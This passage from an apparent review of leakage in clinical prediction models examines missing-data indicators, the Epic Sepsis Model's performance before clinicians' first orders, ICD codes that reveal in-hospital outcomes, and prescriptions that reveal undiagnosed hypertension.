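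They also found that hiding the gaps from the network is difficult. Without indicators, the network did better when they filled gaps with 0 than with the last known value (0.813 against 0.806). They suspected that it had learned to recognise an exact 0 as a missing value. It could also recognise a value carried forward, because real measurements seldom repeat exactly.

### Letting old values fade

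Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, built the time since the last measurement into the network itself. Their model, GRU-D, assumes that an old result becomes less relevant with time and that an unmeasured quantity drifts back towards its average. For each variable it calculates a decay factor

γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

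where δ is the time since the last measurement and the model learns w and b during training. It then uses

x̂ = m·x + (1 − m)·[γ·x_last + (1 − γ)·x_mean]

Here m is 1 if there is a new measurement x and 0 if there isn't, the reverse of Lipton and colleagues' coding. The model uses the new measurement if there is one, and otherwise uses a mixture of the last value and the average.

Suppose a patient's last creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was 3.0, the average is 1.0, w is 0.1 per hour and b is 0. After 5 hours, γ is 0.61 and the model uses a creatinine value of 2.2. After 24 hours, γ is 0.09 and the model uses 1.2. The network's running summary fades by a similar rule, and the network also receives m directly.

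Che and colleagues justify the drift by the body's tendency to correct itself. It also fits hospital practice, because doctors tend to stop repeating a test once they expect it to be normal. But if a doctor stops because the patient is dying and has chosen comfort care, the same rule still moves an alarming value back towards normal, and the network has to learn to distinguish the two cases using the other inputs.

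They tested how well the model predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. On MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, a plain recurrent network with gaps filled by the average had an AUROC of 0.819. Adding m and δ as extra inputs raised this to 0.838, and GRU-D reached 0.853. On a second, smaller set of intensive-care records, the three AUROCs were 0.820, 0.816 and 0.842, so the extra inputs alone did not help there. Adding indicators to simpler models on MIMIC-III raised the AUROC by between nothing (random forest) and 0.024 (support vector machine).

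Not all of that gain comes from the ordering of tests. GRU-D may also fill gaps better. The 99 MIMIC-III variables also included prescriptions and fluids, for which m = 1 means that the patient received the drug or fluid.

These methods are now routine. *SurvBench* (2025), a standard program for preparing hospital data, records the missing values for every feature. It drops features that appear in fewer than 1 percent of time windows. According to its documentation, studies of a single disease may need a higher threshold, because a test specific to that disease could be both rare and highly predictive. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines, also found missingness useful, but cautions that using missingness indicators assumes the reasons for missing data will stay the same.

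### Separating the pattern from the value

Lipton and colleagues' network scored 0.783 using only indicators of which measurements were taken, but adding those indicators to the measured values raised its score by just 0.012. The two kinds of input overlap because both reflect the severity of the illness. How much the indicators appear to contribute therefore depends on the model's other inputs.

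Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, predicted deaths in intensive care from each patient's latest values, then added summaries of how the values had changed over 48 hours, then added the number and timing of the measurements. On 21,682 Boston patients, the AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.870 to 0.876, so the number and timing of measurements helped about a quarter as much as the trends did. They gave no clear benefit when Pike applied the same models to 204 other hospitals. The trends also depend partly on how often staff take measurements, because a trend can be calculated only for a patient whose staff measured something more than once.

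Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, tried to keep test-ordering patterns out of their model. They trained a neural network on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer) or ovarian cancer. It predicted which of 162 diagnoses, including kidney disease, infections and death, would newly appear in the record within two years. They used only 39 routinely ordered tests, averaged repeats from the same day, and filled every gap with a second model's estimates, so that the main model's input did not show which tests had been ordered. The input still showed how many days had measurements and how far apart those days were.

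As a control, they then tested a model given only the number of measurements and the time they spanned. Its mean AUROC was 0.649, against 0.734 for the full model. In a second control, they shuffled which test went into which input channel, leaving the overall intensity of testing unchanged, and the AUROC fell to 0.57. They concluded that the full model depends on the identity and values of the tests and not on ordering.

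That conclusion is too strong. The full model scored 0.234 above chance, and the counts-only model scored 0.149 above chance, nearly two-thirds as much. Only the remaining 0.085 clearly needs the values. The counts don't necessarily account for two-thirds of the full model's accuracy, because the values could supply the same information independently. The shuffling test is also hard to interpret. If a model receives a sodium level in place of a platelet count, its output may be so wrong that it hides any use the model makes of testing intensity.

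Lübberstedt and colleagues also ran a more persuasive check. Tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that led to it, so they repeated the evaluation without any event in the first 90 days after the input period. The AUROC for death barely changed, from 0.697 to 0.696, and for bacterial infections it fell by 0.062. For most complications, the model did more than detect an investigation in progress. The check cannot exclude a longer-lasting effect, in which doctors test frail patients more often for years.

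A better control analysis may not settle the matter. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) proved that when the decision to order a test depends on the quantity it measures, no analysis of a single dataset can divide the predictive information between the value and the order. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors order a lactate test for 200 of 1,000 patients and 100 of the results are high. Among the 800 untested patients, either none or 300 might have high lactate. The records would look the same in both cases, but the order would be a much better guide to lactate in the first.

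The proof also covers filling gaps with a special code, such as −1 for lactate, because the "value" column then also records exactly which patients had the test ordered. The zeros for blood urea nitrogen in the pneumonia data worked in much the same way.

Shahin and colleagues point out that the difficulty goes away for tests that a hospital performs on every patient, because no one decides whether to order them. Many hospitals measure blood pressure in nearly every patient, but laboratory tests are rarely that universal, even those that researchers call routine. In the Munich data, creatinine was available at 86 percent of time points, but the breakdown of white cells by type at only about 12 percent.

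## Did a widely used sepsis model predict sepsis before doctors suspected it?

Sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). The early symptoms are vague, and research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) linked each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality. A model that gave a few hours' warning could therefore save lives.

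Doctors who suspect sepsis order a blood culture, which shows whether bacteria grow from the patient's blood, and a test for lactate, which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. They often start antibiotics and intravenous fluids straight away. These timestamped orders often enter the health record before the patient meets any formal definition of sepsis. A model that learns from them may therefore only detect that doctors already suspect sepsis.

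### A score every 20 minutes

The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the records company Epic Systems. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* cites a company figure that Epic's software holds the records of 54 percent of American patients. The first version of the model was a penalised logistic regression, which discourages large weights during training to limit overfitting. Its inputs included age, existing diseases, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medication. Orders for common antibiotics raised a patient's score. At Michigan's hospital, the model scored every inpatient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 or more set off an alert.

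Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on close to 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67 percent of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly, the patients it could have helped most. It set off an alert in nearly one in five stays, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis.

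In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons for the gap. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and it dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and it had no examples of the cases they missed.

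The 2021 study ignored scores from after a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but it counted scores from before then even if doctors had already begun to act. Kamran and colleagues, a Michigan team that also included Singh, set out to separate those scores from the ones calculated before doctors acted.

### Stopping the clock at the first order

The researchers used 77,582 adult stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Patients counted as septic if they met either of two official American definitions, and 3,766 (4.9 percent) did. They excluded patients who arrived with sepsis and those whose treatment began before anyone recorded their vital signs.

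Nobody records when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so the team used the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as an approximation. In 84.8 percent of the septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The first order was most often for a lactate test (47.1 percent), followed by antibiotics (23.7 percent) and a blood culture (20.0 percent).

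The team then gave each stay a single score, the highest that the model had produced up to a cut-off. They did this because an alert fires the first time the score crosses the threshold. Only the cut-off changed between the three analyses:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
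| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Positive predictive value and sensitivity are for the hospital's alert threshold of 6. The first row includes scores from after the diagnosis, which Kamran and colleagues say have no clinical use. The last row comes closest to showing how the model performs before a doctor suspects sepsis. There, the model did no better than guessing and flagged one septic patient in five.

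Kamran and colleagues also repeated the analysis for each kind of order separately. When they counted only scores from before the blood culture order, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, the largest drop for any single order. Counting only scores from before the fluids order gave an AUROC of 0.61, but that comparison is not very informative because only 29 percent of septic patients had such an order, and it typically came just after they met the sepsis criteria. The AUROC fell to 0.49 with a cut-off at the first diagnostic order (lactate or culture) and to 0.55 with a cut-off at the first treatment order. They interpret this as a sign that the model relied on doctors' intuition, but add that diagnostic orders tend to come earlier, which makes prediction harder for any model.

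### Is 0.47 a fair figure?

An earlier cut-off gives any model less data. The typical septic patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first order, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To test the effect of having less data, Kamran and colleagues divided the septic patients into five groups by how many orders their records held. The model did worse before the first order in every group, but the gap was smaller in groups with more orders.

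They also built a second model that used only vital signs, nurses' assessment scores, demographic details and past visits, with no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Orders can't explain that drop of 0.09, so it must have some other cause, such as the shortage of early data. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so as a rough estimate, more than half of its drop may have nothing to do with the orders among its inputs. Kamran and colleagues attribute the drop in Epic's model to a combination of the orders and the shortage of early data.

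A bigger difficulty is the use of the highest score. The more scores a patient has, the higher the highest one is likely to be, even if the model knows nothing. Suppose that a useless model gives out independent random scores, that a septic patient has n of them and that a patient without sepsis has m. The highest of all n + m scores is equally likely to be any of them, so

P(septic patient has the higher maximum) = n / (n + m)

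This probability is the AUROC, and it equals 0.5 only if n and m are equal. At Michigan, septic patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, which allows about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, or about 258 scores. With these numbers, the useless model would have an AUROC of 15 / 273, or about 0.05. Real scores taken 20 minutes apart are very similar to each other, so the true effect is much smaller, but it still lowers the AUROC. Counting scores from the whole stay raises the AUROC instead, because septic patients stayed a median of 268 hours. The useless model would then reach 0.76, so the whole-stay figure of 0.87 is probably too high.

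This matters only if Kamran and colleagues kept the scores from the entire stay for patients without sepsis. They don't say so explicitly, but their results suggest they did. The positive predictive values and sensitivities imply roughly 14,000 to 16,500 false alarms in each of the three analyses. Many patients without sepsis also receive antibiotics or a lactate test, so if the researchers had discarded the scores after those orders, the number of false alarms should have dropped sharply in the last analysis.

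Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) observed the effect directly in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. They trained a different sepsis model on MIMIC-IV and tested it on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin. When they scored patients without sepsis for the same length of time as patients with it, the AUROC based on highest scores rose.

The four orders are also imperfect signs that doctors suspected sepsis. A quarter of the antibiotic orders for septic patients came more than 11 hours before the patient met the criteria, and some of these may have been for surgery or a minor infection. In such cases, the analysis stopped counting scores before anyone suspected sepsis, so it excluded some that might have been useful.

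The figure of 0.47 therefore does not show that the model had no information about who would develop sepsis. Two findings are more reliable. Before the first order, the order-free model did slightly better than Epic's model (0.51 against 0.47), and both were scored on the same patients over the same periods. The sensitivity of 20 percent depends only on septic patients, so the length of other patients' stays cannot affect it.

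*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) found almost the same sensitivity in 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals in 2019 and 2020. The study measured sensitivity 15 minutes before the first order for a blood culture or an antimicrobial drug, so that the order could not raise the score. At a threshold of 8, Epic's model had flagged 19.7 percent of the 1,324 patients with confirmed sepsis by then. Among all those it ever flagged, the alert came a median of 68 minutes after that point.

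A much older checklist, which looks for signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse, flagged 43.3 percent of the same patients in time. But it also flagged 58 percent of the patients who did not have sepsis at least once during their stay, compared with 27 percent for Epic's model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the alert gave a median warning of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

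A late alert might still help if it prompts a hesitant doctor to act, but the evidence is mixed. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that flagged emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when staff could see the alerts. The Hospitalist covered another study, whose lead researcher said that the alert was not speeding up antibiotic orders and questioned its usefulness.

### Doctors' orders in the definition of sepsis

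Doctors' behaviour still affects a model that excludes antibiotics and cultures from its inputs, because most definitions of sepsis use the same orders. No single test can confirm sepsis, so researchers infer it from the record. Under Sepsis-3, the international definition from 2016, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected infection and their score on a scale of organ damage rises by at least two points. In practice, researchers count an infection as suspected if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics.

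Dutta and colleagues scored one model against three definitions, using 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in and around Boston in 2024:

| Definition | Main use | What sets the time of onset | Share of visits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | Culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ damage | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ damage | 2.0% | 0.85 |

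Whether a patient counts as septic depends partly on how staff then treated them. Among the 135,163 emergency patients who went home without being admitted, 374 met the Sepsis-3 definition but only 6 met the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which normally requires at least four days of antibiotics.

Sepsis definitions that require cultures and antibiotics exclude patients whose sepsis nobody noticed. If a model flags such a patient and staff ignore the alert, the evaluation counts it as a false alarm, even though these are the cases where the model could help most. A model trained on these labels also learns to classify similar patients as not having sepsis. Researchers could avoid the problem by having physicians review charts, but that is impractical for hundreds of thousands of visits.

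The onset time used to label sepsis can also be later than the time when clinicians would start treatment. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, wrote up eight real cases of sepsis and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). If a model warned of sepsis 4 hours before that onset and a hospital started treating patients like these at the warning, they would get antibiotics 3 hours later than the clinicians advised, yet an evaluation based on Sepsis-3 onset would count the prediction as early.

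Eight cases is a small sample. Clinicians reading a written case also have the relevant facts in front of them and time to think, so they would probably act later on a real ward. In Kamran and colleagues' data, which used different definitions, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. But in both studies the doctors' decision typically came before the official onset, so a lead time measured from that onset overstates how much warning the staff get.

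### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to a company statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The label the model predicts changed from one based on billing codes to one based on the Sepsis-3 definition. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it and was relying less on antibiotic orders to identify sepsis. The new version combines many small decision trees, and its inputs still include the drugs and procedures a patient has received.

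Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems between 2023 and 2025. They also repeated the comparison with clinicians, moving the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture:

| Health system | Median stay without sepsis | AUROC before sepsis onset | AUROC before the first order | Positive predictive value |
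|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.7 days | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 1.0 days | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.2 days | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.2 days | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The positive predictive values are for a threshold that catches 60 percent of cases before onset. The new model's AUROC hardly fell when the researchers moved the cut-off to the first order, whereas the old model's fell sharply at Michigan. When the new model correctly flagged a patient, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system.

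Part of the improvement comes from the choice of patients. The earlier Michigan study covered inpatients, and those without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. The new study includes emergency patients who went home, so the typical stay without sepsis was 5 to 24 hours. Short stays leave little time for a high score to appear by chance, and many of these patients were never seriously ill. The AUROC was highest at the two systems with the shortest stays, though those systems also had more sepsis cases that began in the emergency department, which may be easier to predict. Even the old model had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 in these data.

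The comparison between the two versions is more reliable than either version's figures alone, because both scored the same patients over the same periods. The new version performed better at all four health systems, both before sepsis onset and before the first order.

The study has two limitations. Epic advises against using its scores in the first hour for patients without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour before a count was available. This removed 30.1 percent of the septic patients at Michigan. The new model's alerts were also live during the study, and an alert can lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that cause a patient to be counted as septic. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

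Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem of live alerts by running a locally trained copy of the new model and hiding its scores from the staff. They then applied Kamran and colleagues' test and concluded that the model lost no significant accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinical recognition. Their results support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to. For Sepsis-3, they set the time of onset at the first culture or antibiotic order, so excluding scores from after those orders removes almost nothing. The AUROC fell slightly under SEP-1, the only one of the three definitions that does not use those orders.

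The lactate test is more informative, because it is not part of the Sepsis-3 definition. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across thresholds and rises when more of the patients have the outcome, increased from 0.24 to 0.38. The filter had probably removed many patients who never had a lactate test and were not very ill. If so, the 0.75 comes from a sicker group whose patients would be harder for any model to tell apart, and it is impossible to say how much of the drop came from losing information about the order. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was also 0.75, even when all scores from before onset were counted.

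The scoring method affects the new model's results as much as it affected the old one's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without local training on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Using each patient's highest score, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86. When they tested hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the first method is biased in the model's favour, partly because patients without sepsis had short stays (median 4.7 hours). In Kamran and colleagues' data, where patients without sepsis had long stays, the same method would have worked against the model.

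The first version of the model rarely warned of sepsis before doctors acted. The second probably does so for a substantial share of patients, but with three to seven false alarms for each true one, even when each patient is counted only once. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

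Some newer projects are designed with this question in mind. Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes models for children who had not met the criteria for sepsis in their first four hours of emergency care. The models predict which of these children will meet the criteria in the next 48 hours. This design excludes the obvious cases, but a doctor may suspect sepsis and start antibiotics well before a child meets the criteria, so some of the children were probably already being treated for it. The researchers trained the models on visits to five health systems from 2016 to early 2020 and tested them on visits from 2021 and 2022.

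Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, came closer to testing for missed cases. They counted how many septic patients their model flagged before anyone ordered intravenous antibiotics. They separately examined septic patients who had neither a blood culture nor a nurse's sepsis screening order within 30 minutes of triage. That is a loose definition of a missed case, since a doctor might have ordered the culture a minute later.

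## How do diagnosis and billing codes give away the outcome?

Epic's first sepsis model used billing codes as its label. Many research models use diagnosis codes as inputs. Because hospitals finalise these codes after the stay, they can describe the outcome the model has to predict.

### From the note to the bill

In the earlier example, a patient's abdominal pain was followed by diagnoses of appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest. The coder translates the doctors' notes into ICD codes by following the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the national rules published by two US government agencies, CMS and NCHS. Under these rules, coders review the entire record and list conditions that develop during the stay as well as those present at the start, so all three diagnoses end up on one list.

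The codes on the list depend heavily on what the doctors wrote. A coder leaves out an abnormal test result unless a doctor has noted that it matters. If the doctor still calls a diagnosis "probable" or "suspected" when an inpatient goes home, the coder records it as if it were established. For an outpatient, the coder records only what is certain, such as the symptom. Some codes in hospital data therefore stand for diseases that nobody confirmed.

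The codes also affect what the hospital earns. According to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*, an algorithm uses them to assign the stay to a payment group, and codes for severe conditions can justify classifying the case as complicated. Hospitals therefore have a financial reason to record serious complications in full.

The finished list of codes does not show when each diagnosis was made. MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd*, the documentation for the table of codes in MIMIC-IV, lists five columns: the patient, the stay, the code, the ICD version and a rank. The rank does not indicate timing because it follows billing rules, which require, for example, that a patient with sepsis have the infection listed first and the sepsis second. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, add that they removed audit trails when preparing the database, so researchers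 cannot trace how an entry changed.

Some researchers assign their own dates to the codes. reprodicu's *WIP OMOP CDM v5 4 FORMAT* describes a project that converts intensive-care databases to a common format. The project dates the codes to the end of each intensive-care stay, even though coders assign them at the end of the whole hospital stay. If a patient has two intensive-care stays and a cardiac arrest during the second, the converted data will also show the arrest at the end of the first. A model that relied on those dates would receive the code for the arrest before the arrest happened.

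### Predicting death from the finished codes

Ramadan and colleagues tested how well models could predict death in hospital from these codes. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 8,417 (2.0 percent) ended in death. (Their abstract instead reports 8,573 deaths among 180,640 patients, or 4.7 percent, and the paper does not explain why the death counts differ.) The models received only the ICD codes from the same admission. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

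Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.976, and two tree-based models had AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.973. All three scored higher than published models that had also used many other features.

The logistic regression shows which codes mattered most. Each code has an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of death if the patient's other codes stay the same. An odds ratio of 98, for example, turns a 1 percent risk into a risk of about 50 percent. These are some of the 20 codes with the highest odds ratios:

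| Code | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | When staff would usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain, with deep coma | 390 (29 to 5,284) | On arrival or later |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 (160 to 302) | When it happens, before or during the stay |
| Brain death | 113 (13 to 948) | At death |
| Palliative care | 98 (83 to 116) | When the aim of care changes |
| Ruptured abdominal aneurysm | 31 (15 to 65) | Often on arrival |

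Brain death is a form of death, so its code records the outcome rather than predicting it. Doctors often choose palliative care because they expect the patient to die. The codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders were among the top four features in both tree-based models. Even if a hospital entered these two codes immediately, a model that used them would mostly repeat the doctors' prognosis.

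But some of the strongest codes do not depend on hindsight. A ruptured aneurysm is often the reason a patient comes to hospital, and some cardiac arrests happen before arrival. The AUROC of 0.976 shows that the finished codes nearly give away the outcome, but Ramadan and colleagues had no times for the codes, so they could not tell how much of that accuracy came from what staff learned later. They do not report a model restricted to codes from earlier admissions, which would have been a useful baseline.

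### A scratched cornea

A superficial injury of the cornea, the clear front of the eye, was the 17th most important feature in one of the tree-based models, although it has almost no effect on whether a patient survives. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that the code marks stable patients, because doctors who document minor problems probably have no major ones to deal with. Hripcsak and colleagues found a related pattern in pneumonia patients, where those who died quickly had sparse records.

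This explanation is plausible, but Ramadan and colleagues did not test it. The importance score measures how much a feature improved the model's fit, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Corneal scratches also happen to patients under anaesthesia or heavy sedation, whose eyes may not close fully, so the code could instead identify patients who had surgery or were on a ventilator. If the explanation is right, deleting obvious codes such as brain death would not fix the model, because a list of minor complaints would still indicate that the stay had gone well.

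### How common is the mistake?

To find out how often researchers use these codes, Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for prediction studies based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. They sorted the results by citations per year and took the first 50 studies for each version of the database that built a prediction model. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happened in the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2 percent) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs.

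This was a sample of frequently cited studies, not a random one, so the share could be higher or lower across all research that uses MIMIC. Ramadan and colleagues suspect the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where the documentation is usually worse, but acknowledge they have no evidence for this.

They also write that both versions of MIMIC explicitly warn against using the codes in this way, but neither version's page on the codes includes a warning against predicting same-stay outcomes from them. According to the older version's page, *diagnoses icd*, the codes are generated for billing at the end of the stay. According to the newer version's page, the hospital bills diagnoses on discharge, after trained staff have read the signed notes. A careful reader could work out the problem from either statement.

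Ramadan and colleagues did not retrain the 37 models without the codes, so their review does not show how much accuracy the models would lose. A model that used codes only to identify long-standing diabetes might lose almost none, while one that used the full list might lose a lot.

A single leaking feature can greatly inflate a model's measured performance. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues predicted which COVID-19 patients would go to intensive care, once with mechanical ventilation as an input and once without it. Ventilation usually starts after a patient reaches intensive care, so it reveals the outcome. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the positive predictive value from 49 to 17 percent.

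### Which codes could a model use?

Codes from earlier admissions are the safest choice. Ramadan and colleagues caution that even these can change while the hospital settles the bill with an insurer. A patient who returns within a few days may also arrive before the coder has finished coding the previous stay.

Chronic conditions such as diabetes often carry over from one visit to the next, and developers can assume that doctors know about the ones already on record. They can't assume this for every chronic condition, because doctors sometimes discover a patient's diabetes during the current stay. In MIMIC, a researcher can check whether the code for a condition also appears in an earlier admission.

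Using chronic conditions coded during the current visit as predictors can also leak the type of visit. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* notes that an emergency patient's codes may cover only the presenting complaint, while an inpatient's codes may also include unrelated chronic diseases. A model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission could therefore learn that a diabetes code means the hospital admitted the patient.

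Problem lists, where clinicians track a patient's conditions, are a less certain case. Ramadan and colleagues think diagnoses from a time-stamped problem list could be usable, though they would still reflect what clinicians thought. Johnson and colleagues added such a list to MIMIC from the intensive-care system in 2022, although Ramadan and colleagues say MIMIC has none. Most of its entries concern the care plan and are timed at nurses' shift changes, at 7 a.m. or 7 p.m. An entry's time may therefore show when a shift changed rather than when someone first noticed the problem.

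American hospitals also attach a flag to most diagnosis codes to show whether the condition was present on admission. Keeping only the codes marked "yes" doesn't limit a model to what was known at admission, because coders assign the flags after they have finished the codes. CMS and NCHS set no deadline for making the diagnosis and say it may take several days. A disease that doctors identify later still counts as present on admission if it caused a symptom the patient arrived with.

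If doctors find the appendicitis on the third day, the coder still marks it "yes" for present on admission. A model that makes its prediction on the first day would receive the diagnosis two days early. The septic shock and cardiac arrest developed later and would be marked "no", so leaving out codes marked "no" removes the worst leaks but keeps the appendicitis code. Payment may also influence the flags. According to CMS's *Coding*, the agency withholds extra payment for certain complications that patients can acquire in hospital if the condition was not present on admission.

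### Drugs that reveal an unrecorded diagnosis

A drug prescription can reveal a diagnosis before any code does. Unlike a code from the final bill, the prescription is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so checking dates would not expose the problem.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, tried to predict which people in Maine would develop high blood pressure. They trained a model on the 2013 records of 823,627 people and tested it on the 2014 records of 680,810 people. The label was a first diagnosis code for hypertension in the following year. The AUROC was 0.917 on the 2013 records and 0.870 on the 2014 records, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier hypertension models. Ye and colleagues attributed the higher AUROC to machine learning and to predictors that others had ignored.

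One study that built a model to predict hypertension excluded people who already had a recorded diagnosis, but not people who were taking drugs for it. Of the model's 169 features, 98 were prescriptions. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues found in the paper's appendix that five of the six most important features were common blood pressure drugs: lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan. They objected that the model could be identifying people who already had hypertension but no recorded diagnosis, which a doctor could work out from the prescriptions without a model.

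Ye and colleagues acknowledged that some people with hypertension probably had no recorded diagnosis, but they treated this only as a reason the study might underestimate how common the disease was. Elsewhere in the paper, they inferred diagnoses of depression, anxiety and schizophrenia from patients' prescriptions, because Maine had blocked access to mental health records for privacy reasons.

The high rate of new cases also suggests that many were not new. In the training group, 11.2 percent received a first diagnosis within one year, although nearly half of the group was under 35. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* reported 9.7 percent over ten years, counting men as new cases when they received blood pressure drugs. The populations and definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. The Maine data began in January 2013, so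 the team had only one year of records to check for earlier diagnoses in the training group.

A simple formula shows how existing cases can raise the AUROC. Let u be the share of labelled cases who already had hypertension. Let A₁ be the probability that the model ranks one of them above a person without the label, and let A₂ be the same probability for a truly new case. Then

AUROC = u·A₁ + (1 − u)·A₂

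Suppose half of the cases were old ones that the model could recognise from their drugs, with an AUROC of 0.99 (A₁). If the AUROC for the other half (A₂) were only 0.75, the overall AUROC would still be 0.87, the same as in the Maine test.

Existing cases cannot fully explain the high score. Some of these drugs also treat heart failure or protect the kidneys, so people who are prescribed them may not have hypertension. Age also made the task easier, since 89 percent of the people in the model's lowest risk group were under 35. Among people aged 65 and over, the AUROC was 0.744, even with the drugs included.

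Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for a new AUROC with the leak removed, which would have shown how much the drugs contributed. The journal invited the Maine study's corresponding author to reply but received no response. The 2018 paper reports that the model was already in use across the state.

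## How do clinical notes give away the outcome to language models?

Diagnosis codes summarise what doctors wrote, and many prediction models now use that text directly. Unlike a diagnosis code in MIMIC, a note usually has a date, which should make it easier to leave out later information. But the date applies to the whole note, and its sentences may come from different days.

### From the admission note to the discharge summary

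Hospital staff write several kinds of notes during a stay. A doctor usually starts the admission note, also called the history and physical, within hours of the patient's arrival. It covers the complaint, past illnesses, current drugs, the examination and an initial plan. Doctors then write progress notes, typically every day, about what has changed and what they will do next. Nurses write notes more often, and may record who visited or when they called a doctor. The discharge summary comes last and describes the whole stay for whoever treats the patient next.

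A note can have separate timestamps for when it was opened, last edited and signed. Suppose a doctor opens an admission note at 10 p.m., leaves the assessment blank and fills it in at noon the next day, after a scan. If the database keeps only the opening time, the assessment, with the scan result in it, appears to have been written 14 hours earlier than it was.

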